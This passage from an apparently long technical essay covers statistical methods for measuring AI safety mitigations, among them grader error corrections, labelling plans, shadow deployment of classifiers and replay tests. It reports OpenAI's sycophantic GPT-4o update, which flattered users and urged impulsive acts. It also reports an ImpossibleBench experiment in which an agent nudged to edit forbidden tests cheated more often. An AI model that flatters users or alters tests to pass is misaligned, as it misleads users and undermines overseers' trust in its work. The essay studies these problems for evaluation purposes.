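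The bias could make a safety mitigation look either worse or better in a small test than it would after launch. A filter that learns from logged attacks may look worse because most of the logs show attacks on the old system. But while only 10% of users encounter the filter, few attackers have reason to look for a way around it, so it may look better.

Zheng and Zhao suggest training each arm's model only on that arm's data, with balanced traffic, but warn that this can require too many resources. A less demanding check is to raise the new version's share in stages, including an even split, and see whether the estimated effect changes. Drift could also change the estimate, so a company would learn more by using different shares in different regions at the same time.

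### When the grader gets harm wrong

At this scale, an automated grader has to decide which conversations count as harmful. Let s be its sensitivity, the proportion of harmful conversations it flags, and f its false-positive rate, the proportion of harmless ones it flags. If the true harm rate is p, the grader reports

f + (s − f)·p

If both arms have the same s and f, the measured effect is (s − f)·τ. With s = 80% and f = 1%, the chatbot's harm rates appear to be 1.79% and 1.20% instead of 1% and 0.25%. The absolute reduction shrinks from 0.75 points to 0.59, and the relative reduction from 75% to 33%. The company can divide the measured difference by s − f to recover the true effect, but the false alarms still add noise, so it needs 3.8 times as much traffic as with a perfect grader.

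Grader error rates that differ between arms are more dangerous. Suppose a mitigation prevents no harm but makes the model's harmful answers vaguer, so that the grader catches 80% of them in the control arm and 40% in the mitigated arm. With a true harm rate of 1% in both arms and no false positives, measured harm is 0.8% in the control arm and 0.4% in the mitigated arm, so the mitigation appears to halve harm. More traffic would make the company more confident in this result without correcting it.

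Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate s and f from conversations that humans have also labelled, then solve the formula above for p. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction from 1978. Their confidence interval includes the uncertainty in s and f, which matters a great deal for rare harms. If the company estimates f separately in each arm from 1,000 harmless conversations, the uncertainty in f alone gives the corrected effect a standard error of about 0.56 points. Reducing this to 0.05 would take about 127,000 labelled harmless conversations per arm.

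Prediction-powered inference corrects the grader's harm rate over all conversations by subtracting the average difference between the grader's and human verdicts in a random labelled sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this estimate has a smaller large-sample variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. They also show that a tuned version, which multiplies the grader's verdicts by a constant λ, reaches the efficiency bound for yes-or-no outcomes.

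The tuning is essential when harm is rare. With human labels on a random 2,500 of the 50,000 control conversations, the estimated harm rate has a standard error of 0.28 percentage points under Rogan–Gladen and 0.23 under the untuned method. Both are worse than the 0.20 from using the human labels alone. The tuned method gives 0.16 because it counts each flag as less than half a harm, which is roughly right when more than half of all flags are false alarms.

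Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because it stays valid when the labelled conversations come from a different mix of traffic, as long as s and f are the same in both mixes. The other methods can be biased when the mix differs. This is a good reason to use the correction if a company has only an old labelled set. In a live test, however, the company can label a random sample from each arm, which removes the problem and also accounts for graders that behave differently in the two arms.

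### Which conversations humans should label

The labelled sample does not have to give every conversation the same chance. Armstrong's rule for limited review capacity works for the grader's verdict as well as for the risk flag, and it has its own efficiency bound. Let G be the grader's verdict, μ(G) the probability of harm given that verdict, σ²(G) = μ(G)(1 − μ(G)) the remaining variance, and π(G) the chance that a human labels the conversation. For one arm's harm rate, the bound on n × variance, with n the number of conversations in the arm, is

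Var(μ(G)) + E[σ²(G)/π(G)]

The best π is again proportional to the standard deviation, σ(G), up to a maximum of 1. In the control arm, 45% of flagged conversations are harmful, compared with 0.2% of the others. If humans can label 5% of the arm, they should label 47% of its flagged conversations and 4.2% of the rest. Most of the labels still go to unflagged conversations because there are so many of them. Labelling only flagged conversations would miss the fifth of the harm that occurs in unflagged ones, and the bound would be infinite.

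The table shows the whole test, with an even split and 5% of each arm labelled except in the last row.

| Labelling plan | V | Standard error with 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels, no grader | 0.496 | 0.22 points |
| Grader and random labels | 0.351 | 0.19 points |
| Grader and best choice of labels | 0.149 | 0.12 points |
| Humans label everything | 0.025 | 0.05 points |

Choosing carefully which conversations to label helps far more than adding a grader to a random sample. But the 0.12 is optimistic for a test of this size. The labeled sample of unflagged conversations would contain about four missed harms in the control arm and one in the mitigated arm, each counting for about 24. That is too few for a normal approximation, so the company should plan for more labels or use a more sensitive grader.

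Human labels contain errors too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* points out that a company that treats them as the truth measures only how well the grader agrees with its annotators. The paper gives a correction for known human error rates, but it requires human and grader mistakes to be independent given the true label, so it fails if both miss the same subtle cases.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

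A test can also measure its outcomes accurately but omit the one that matters. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

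OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Its A/B tests tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, but none of its evaluations before launch specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

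A larger A/B test would not have helped. If people like flattery, more data would only have measured their preference for this model more precisely. The training probably made the problem worse, because the update added a reward based on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this reward and the update's other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. When training and testing use the same measure, a model that learns to exploit the measure will also do well in the test.

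OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations and to block launches on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good. By the launch of GPT-5 that summer, it was measuring sycophancy in live A/B tests. That fixed this gap, but a company can only measure harms that someone has already thought of. The best evidence OpenAI had before launch was the testers' vague unease, which would have had no weight in any variance formula.

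### Agents and repeated interventions

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, for example by looking up an order, checking a policy and issuing a refund. A mitigation such as having a second model review risky actions can apply several times within one task. Each review may change what the agent does next, including how many more actions it proposes, so the task can't be modeled as one assignment with one outcome.

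Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, randomise review at every decision point instead of once per task. Whenever the agent proposes an action eligible for review, a coin flip determines whether a reviewer checks it first. The agent then continues, and the experimenters record the outcome at the end of the task. They can use the same data to answer three questions.

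| Quantity | What happens at other decisions | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of intervening at one decision | Later interventions remain random | AIPW with the known probabilities |
| Effect of intervening at one decision | No later interventions | A model of how effects depend on the task's history |
| Gain from a whole policy, such as reviewing every cancellation | The policy decides throughout, compared with never intervening | The same kind of model, fitted for each policy |

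In τ-bench Retail, where an agent serves simulated shop customers, Sawarni and colleagues used GPT-6 Luna to review two smaller models. For GPT-5 nano, review raised the success rate both for actions that read data and for actions that changed it. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the effect was close to zero across all reading actions but positive for looking up account details. They also estimated the gains of nine review policies for GPT-5 nano from 2,280 randomised runs, then checked each policy with 456 new runs. Both sets of estimates were positive for all nine policies, and eight of the estimates from the new runs fell inside the intervals estimated from the original runs.

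In ToolSandbox, a simulated phone, reviewing time and calculation actions raised GPT-5 nano's score by 1.8 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 3.8. For one tool in that group, which builds timestamps, the gain was 6.9 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 12.6. The difference may be real, but the study covers 49 overlapping groups without adjusting for multiple comparisons. Even if review had no effect anywhere, two or three of the 49 intervals would exclude zero on average. Sawarni and colleagues recommend confirming such findings in a separate trial.

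The third experiment measured a risk instead of a protection. In ImpossibleBench, some coding tasks have contradictory tests, so an agent can pass only by cheating. After failed attempts, Qwen3.5 Flash received either a neutral note or one that encouraged it to edit the tests, which the rules forbade. The note encouraging edits raised the violation rate by 9.4 percentage points after the fifth failure and 3.3 points after the first, though the intervals overlap. The effect differed more clearly with the agent's progress. It was 5.7 points when at least 80% of the tests passed and 0.3 points when fewer than half did. An operator with limited review capacity could therefore concentrate reviews on agents that are close to finishing.

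Decisions within one run share an outcome, so Sawarni and colleagues add up the scores within each run before computing standard errors. A company should do the same within each user. They treat the runs as independent, although the retail experiment ran each of 228 tasks ten times, so their intervals may be too narrow when applied to new tasks.

Precision falls quickly with the number of decisions if the company wants to evaluate a whole policy. With a fair coin at each of T decisions, only one run in 2^T follows a given policy throughout. For ten decisions, that is one in 1,024, or about two of the 2,280 retail runs. If nothing along the way helps to predict the outcome, the bound for the policy's average outcome is

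σ² · 2^T

where σ² is the variance of the outcome under that policy. With one decision this is the familiar σ²/0.5, and with ten it is 512 times as large. Information that predicts the outcome early reduces the loss, because variation resolved at step t is multiplied only by 2^t.

Sawarni and colleagues avoid most of this loss by assuming that the effect of each intervention follows a formula based on recorded features, such as the proposed tool and earlier errors. They can then subtract the estimated effects of interventions that the policy would not have made, so every run contributes to the estimate. Hahn's bound does not assume such a formula. If the formula is wrong, the intervals can miss the true gain however many runs there are.

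A company can also change the probability that it reviews each action. If it lowers this from 50% to 10%, about 35% of ten-decision runs will have no review, which makes the never-review baseline easy to estimate but makes policies that review often harder to evaluate. If only one policy matters, the company should randomise whole tasks between that policy and no review, which is an ordinary two-arm test.

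## Gaining precision by replaying traffic or changing the question

Hahn's bound is high because a live test shows each conversation's outcome under only one arm. A patient cannot both take a drug and go without it, but an AI company can send the same prompt to both versions of its model, grade both answers and show the user only one. It can also lower the variance by using other data or asking a narrower question. These methods change the data, the assumptions or the quantity being estimated, so a different bound applies.

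### Grading both answers to the same prompt

Hahn's formula divides σ₁²(x) by e(x) because the company sees Y(1) for only a fraction e(x) of units. If it sees both outcomes for each of n prompts, it can simply average the differences Y(1) − Y(0). Without further assumptions no regular estimator does better in large samples, and the variance is

Var(Y(1) − Y(0))/n = (σ₁² + σ₀² − 2·Cov(Y(1), Y(0)))/n

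where σ₁² and σ₀² are the outcome variances over all traffic. Hahn's formula has no covariance term, because a live test never shows both outcomes of one conversation and so gives no evidence about how they are related.

Suppose the chatbot's mitigation only removes harms. The difference is then −1 for 0.75% of prompts and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.0075 × 0.9925 ≈ 0.0074. The best split in a live test gives 0.0223, three times as much. But replaying n prompts takes 2n answers, and a live test with 2n conversations would have a variance of 0.0112/n, compared with 0.0074/n for replay. Replay therefore needs a third fewer answers for the same precision.

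The assumption that the mitigation only removes harms fits an output filter well, because the filter either blocks an existing answer or lets it through. The company can run the filter on the control arm's answer instead of generating a second one, and its graders need to read only the answers that the filter would block, since all other pairs are identical.

Measuring the effect of refusal training by replaying a prompt requires generating two separate answers, one with the training and one without. Because models generate answers with some randomness, the two outcomes are correlated only to the extent that some prompts are riskier than others.

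| Design | Answers per prompt | n × variance |
|---|---|---|
| Live test, even split | 1 | 0.0248 |
| Live test, best split | 1 | 0.0223 |
| Replay, harm unrelated to the prompt | 2 | 0.0124 |
| Replay, harm depends only on the 2% risk flag | 2 | 0.0108 |
| Replay, mitigation only removes harms | 2 (1 for a filter) | 0.0074 |

If harm is unrelated to the prompt, replay is exactly as precise as an evenly split live test with twice the traffic. The company can also draw several answers to each prompt from each arm and average them. If harm depends only on the risk flag, ten answers per arm lower the variance from 0.0108/n to 0.0027/n. This requires twenty answers per prompt, but it may be worthwhile for rare prompts such as messages from people in crisis.

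A safety team benefits even more from not having to show anyone the control arm's answer. Reaching a standard error of 0.05 percentage points in a live test without covariates causes at least 297 excess harms. A company that has already launched the mitigation can instead generate the old model's answers in the background and show users only the new ones. As long as "harm" means a bad answer, the company can measure the effect as precisely as it likes without any excess harm.

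### Constitutional Classifiers in shadow deployment

In a shadow deployment, a company runs a new system on live inputs and records what it would have done, without acting on it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a shadow deployment of filters that guard Anthropic's Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe that needs little compute reads the model's internal activations during every exchange and sends suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier. On Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the probe sent about 5.5% to the classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

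Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38% for the first version of the filters, but the two numbers measure different things. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that refusals in 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations were 0.38 percentage points more common with the filters than without them. Those filters covered only chemical weapons and guarded an older model.

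Cunningham and colleagues also report that their own version of the earlier system refused 0.073% of production queries in its first week. The fall from 0.073% to 0.05% is just under a third, while Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a fall of 87%. Even the comparison with 0.073% involves different models and different weeks. Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, whereas Cunningham and colleagues define it in their paper as the share of all queries refused. The two descriptions agree only if almost every refused query was harmless.

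The earlier measurement shows how much pairing can improve precision. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement of the first paper, the 0.38-point increase in the refusal rate was not statistically significant. Its error bars treat each system's refusal rate as a separate sample. If the model without filters refused 2% of conversations (an invented figure), the standard error of the difference would be 0.29 points under that approach. If both systems instead started from the same answers and the filters could only add refusals, the increase would consist of 19 conversations that only the filtered system refused. Its standard error would be 0.09 points, putting the increase more than four standard errors from zero. If the model wrote new answers for each system, the pairs would be noisier and the increase less clear.

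The shadow deployment measured how much the filters would increase refusals, but not how much harm they would prevent. Evidence of protection came from paid attackers, who spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. Ordinary traffic in the shadow deployment could not have provided this evidence, because the filters blocked nobody and attackers therefore had nothing to get around.

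### What users do after the answer

A replay is exact only up to the first answer that differs between the arms. The user's next logged message was a reply to the old answer, and nobody knows what the user would have written after the new one. Like a test on a fixed list of prompts, replay therefore can't show how users respond, whether they keep trying, or whether they come to harm weeks later.

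Grading only the first answer can miss much of a mitigation's effect. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) simulated 810 conversations between chatbots and users with psychiatric vulnerabilities. Concerning behaviour by the chatbots increased as the conversations went on. In a paired experiment, the researchers continued each of 482 conversations twice from the first clearly concerning reply, once keeping that reply and once replacing it with a safer rewrite. The versions with the safer reply remained less concerning over the next five turns, by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, with no clear sign that the difference was fading.

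The users in that study were language models instructed to provoke failures. A company that extends its replays this way learns how its mitigation affects simulated users, and has to assume that real users would react similarly.

A live test can check what a replay found. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Airbnb replaced a customer-support assistant in which one model both decided what to do and wrote the reply with one that splits these jobs between two models. Airbnb first ran production requests through both assistants while users saw only the old one's replies. The new assistant routed users to human agents, or offered to, less often. Airbnb then randomly assigned 1,328 users to the old assistant and 1,346 to the new one.

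| | Old assistant | New assistant | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that route a user to a human on request | 5.60% | 3.08% | −4.1 to −0.9 |
| Replies that offer a human agent | 9.56% | 2.49% | −8.1 to −5.8 |
| Actual handoffs to a human | 8.56% | 8.20% | not given |

The live test confirmed the replay's result for the replies, but actual handoffs hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues take this as a good sign, because it suggests that users who needed a person still reached one. It is also a warning for safety teams, because one kind of reply became 74% rarer while what happened to users stayed almost the same.

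Getting reliable evidence on what users did took far more traffic than getting it on what the assistant wrote. The replay could not measure how often users solved their problem without human help. In the small live test, this rate rose by 5.1 percentage points, with an interval from −2 to 12. Over a longer period with about 139,000 sessions per arm, it rose by about 1.8 points, and the gain was statistically clear.

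### Keeping the serving conditions equal

Replay also assumes that the model behaves the same offline as in production. Servers usually process requests in batches, and batch size can change how the hardware rounds numbers, which occasionally turns a refusal into an answer.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, ran the same prompts through the same small models at different batch sizes, with random word choice switched off. An automated scorer found that 0.51% of safety labels changed. Kadadekar read 63 of the changed cases and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. Across 15 models, the automated rate ranged from zero to 2.39%. Rerunning 55 prompts whose results had changed before produced 22 changes with standard software and none with software that makes the arithmetic independent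 of the batch.

These rates are low and come from small models and from prompts chosen to test refusals, so they are weak evidence of how large the problem is in a commercial chatbot. But the changes matter because they need not cancel out. In the 15-model study, 159 answers became refusals and 81 refusals became answers. If a company took the control arm's answers from its live logs and generated the mitigated arm's answers offline, it could mistake such an imbalance for an effect of the mitigation. It should generate both under the same conditions. It can also replay logged prompts through the old model and compare the new answers with the logged ones. Any systematic difference must come from the replay itself.

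### Using old logs as a control arm

A company usually has millions of conversations from before the mitigation existed. Training the outcome predictions for AIPW on them is safe, but only helps the company reach Hahn's bound. Using them as control data can lower the variance much further. If the company could learn the control arm's harm rate exactly from the logs, it could give everyone the mitigation, and V would be σ₁² ≈ 0.0025, a ninth of its value at the best split.

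This gain depends on assuming that harm without the mitigation would be as common now as it was then. Hahn's bound applies when both harm rates are unknown. Treating the control rate as known makes the problem easier, which is why the bound is lower. If the control rate has since risen from 1% to 1.1%, the estimate is wrong by 0.1 percentage points, about six times the standard error in a test of 100,000 conversations.

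A concurrent control arm could check the assumption, but the check needs more control conversations than the logs save. Detecting a rise of 0.1 points at three standard errors takes about 89,000 control conversations. Without any logs, 39,600 are enough to measure the mitigation's effect with a standard error of 0.05 points, provided the mitigated arm is very large. The company will therefore be most tempted to use old logs when it has too little control traffic to check whether they are reliable.

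### Choosing which conversations enter the test

If grading is expensive, the company can fill its test with the conversations that tell it most. Kato, Oga and colleagues (2024), in *Active Adaptive Experimental Design for Treatment Effect Estimation with Covariate Choice*, derive the efficiency bound for an experimenter who chooses both the mix of units and the split between arms. They assume that the experimenter knows how common each kind of unit is in the target population, so the term Var(τ(X)) disappears. The best design keeps the Neyman allocation within each kind of traffic. It picks each kind in proportion to its share of traffic times σ₁(x) + σ₀(x), then reweights the results to match the population. The part of the bound that depends on the design falls from

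E[(σ₁(X) + σ₀(X))²] to (E[σ₁(X) + σ₀(X)])²

By Jensen's inequality, the second expression is never larger than the first. For the chatbot with its risk flag, the bound falls from 0.0169 to 0.0066. In the test, 19% of conversations would come from the flagged 2% of traffic.

Hahn's bound still holds if n counts every conversation the company could have used. The company must screen about 970,000 conversations to find 19,400 flagged ones for a test of 100,000, and randomising all 970,000 would give a much more precise estimate, so choosing which conversations to include helps only if something other than traffic is scarce.

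In a live test, the chosen mix also causes about three times as many excess harms as random entry at equal precision, because it withholds the mitigation from many more risky conversations. Replay avoids these extra harms, so choosing the mix makes more sense in replay. If the mitigation only removes harms, replaying a well-chosen mix of prompts lowers the variance from 0.0074/n to 0.0022/n.

### Early signs of later harm

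Some harms appear long after the conversation, and a company may not want to wait for them. Kawato (2026), in *Adaptive experiments with observational data*, combines a new experiment, which records only early outcomes S, with older records that link such outcomes to the late outcome Y. The analyst uses the older records to predict Y from S and the covariates. This prediction, called the surrogate index, then replaces the late outcome in the experiment. With n units in the experiment and N older records, the bound on the variance is

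V_test/n + V_records/N

If the experiment draws the same mix of units as the target population, V_test is E[v₁(X)/e(X) + v₀(X)/(1 − e(X))], where v₁ and v₀ are the variances of the index in the two arms. The best split is again a Neyman allocation, with the index in place of the outcome.

Suppose the chatbot's harms occur weeks later, and that an early warning sign appears in 2% of control conversations and 0.5% of mitigated ones. In plentiful older records, half of the conversations with the sign led to harm and no others did. The index is then 0.5 if the sign appears and 0 otherwise. With an even split, V is 0.0123, about half of the 0.0248 it would be if the company waited to measure the harms themselves. The index varies less than the harms because it leaves out the random variation in which conversations with the sign lead to harm.

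This gain depends on an assumption called surrogacy, which requires that, among units with the same early outcomes and covariates, the treatment makes no further difference to the late outcome. The link between early and late outcomes must also be the same in the experiment as in the older records, and the two populations must respond alike once covariates are taken into account. These assumptions rule out some possibilities, so the resulting bound applies to a narrower problem. If the mitigation stops the milder cases and 80% of the remaining warning signs lead to harm, the true reduction is 0.60 percentage points, but the company will report 0.75 however long it runs the test.

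The choice of early outcome also affects the design. Kawato simulated a test of how shopping coupons affect long-term spending. Choosing and splitting customers according to the surrogate index cut the variance by 13.1% compared with representative sampling and an even split. Using immediate purchases instead raised the variance by 9.8%.

A proxy can go badly wrong even for a simple outcome. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* tries replacing readers' clicks on news headlines with a language model's predictions, using an archive of thousands of past tests. The raw predictions recovered only 39% of the effect on real readers. Flexible statistical models trained on past results corrected the predictions well enough to match the human effect within sampling error, but a linear correction missed it by 3.8 standard errors. Spotify notes that nobody can verify the necessary assumptions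 for a new treatment, and that they become less plausible the more it differs from earlier ones. Early proxies are therefore a reasonable choice for the tenth version of a familiar filter but a poor one for a new kind of mitigation.

### Measuring the effect in risky traffic only

A company can also keep Hahn's bound and estimate the effect in a smaller population. In a test of 100,000 conversations, about 2,000 carry the risk flag. Among these, the mitigation lowers the harm rate from 40% to 10%. With an even split, Hahn's formula gives V = 0.66 per flagged conversation, so the estimated reduction of 30 percentage points has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. The effect is about 16 or 17 standard errors from zero, the same as when the company analyses all 100,000 conversations with the flag as a covariate. But the company has to grade only about 2,000 conversations instead of 100,000,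 and the test causes 300 excess harms instead of about 374.

This estimate requires no assumption, but it leaves out the 20% of harm that arises in unflagged traffic. The flagged conversations account for 0.60 points of the overall reduction of about 0.75. If the company assumes that the mitigation never adds harm elsewhere, it can report 0.60 points as a minimum reduction for all traffic, with a standard error of 0.04.

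The flag must depend only on what the company knew before assignment. If the classifier read whole conversations instead of opening requests, a mitigation that kept conversations from turning dangerous would also keep them from being flagged. The flagged conversations in the mitigated arm would then be the ones the mitigation had failed to keep safe, so the comparison would understate its effect and could make a good mitigation look useless.
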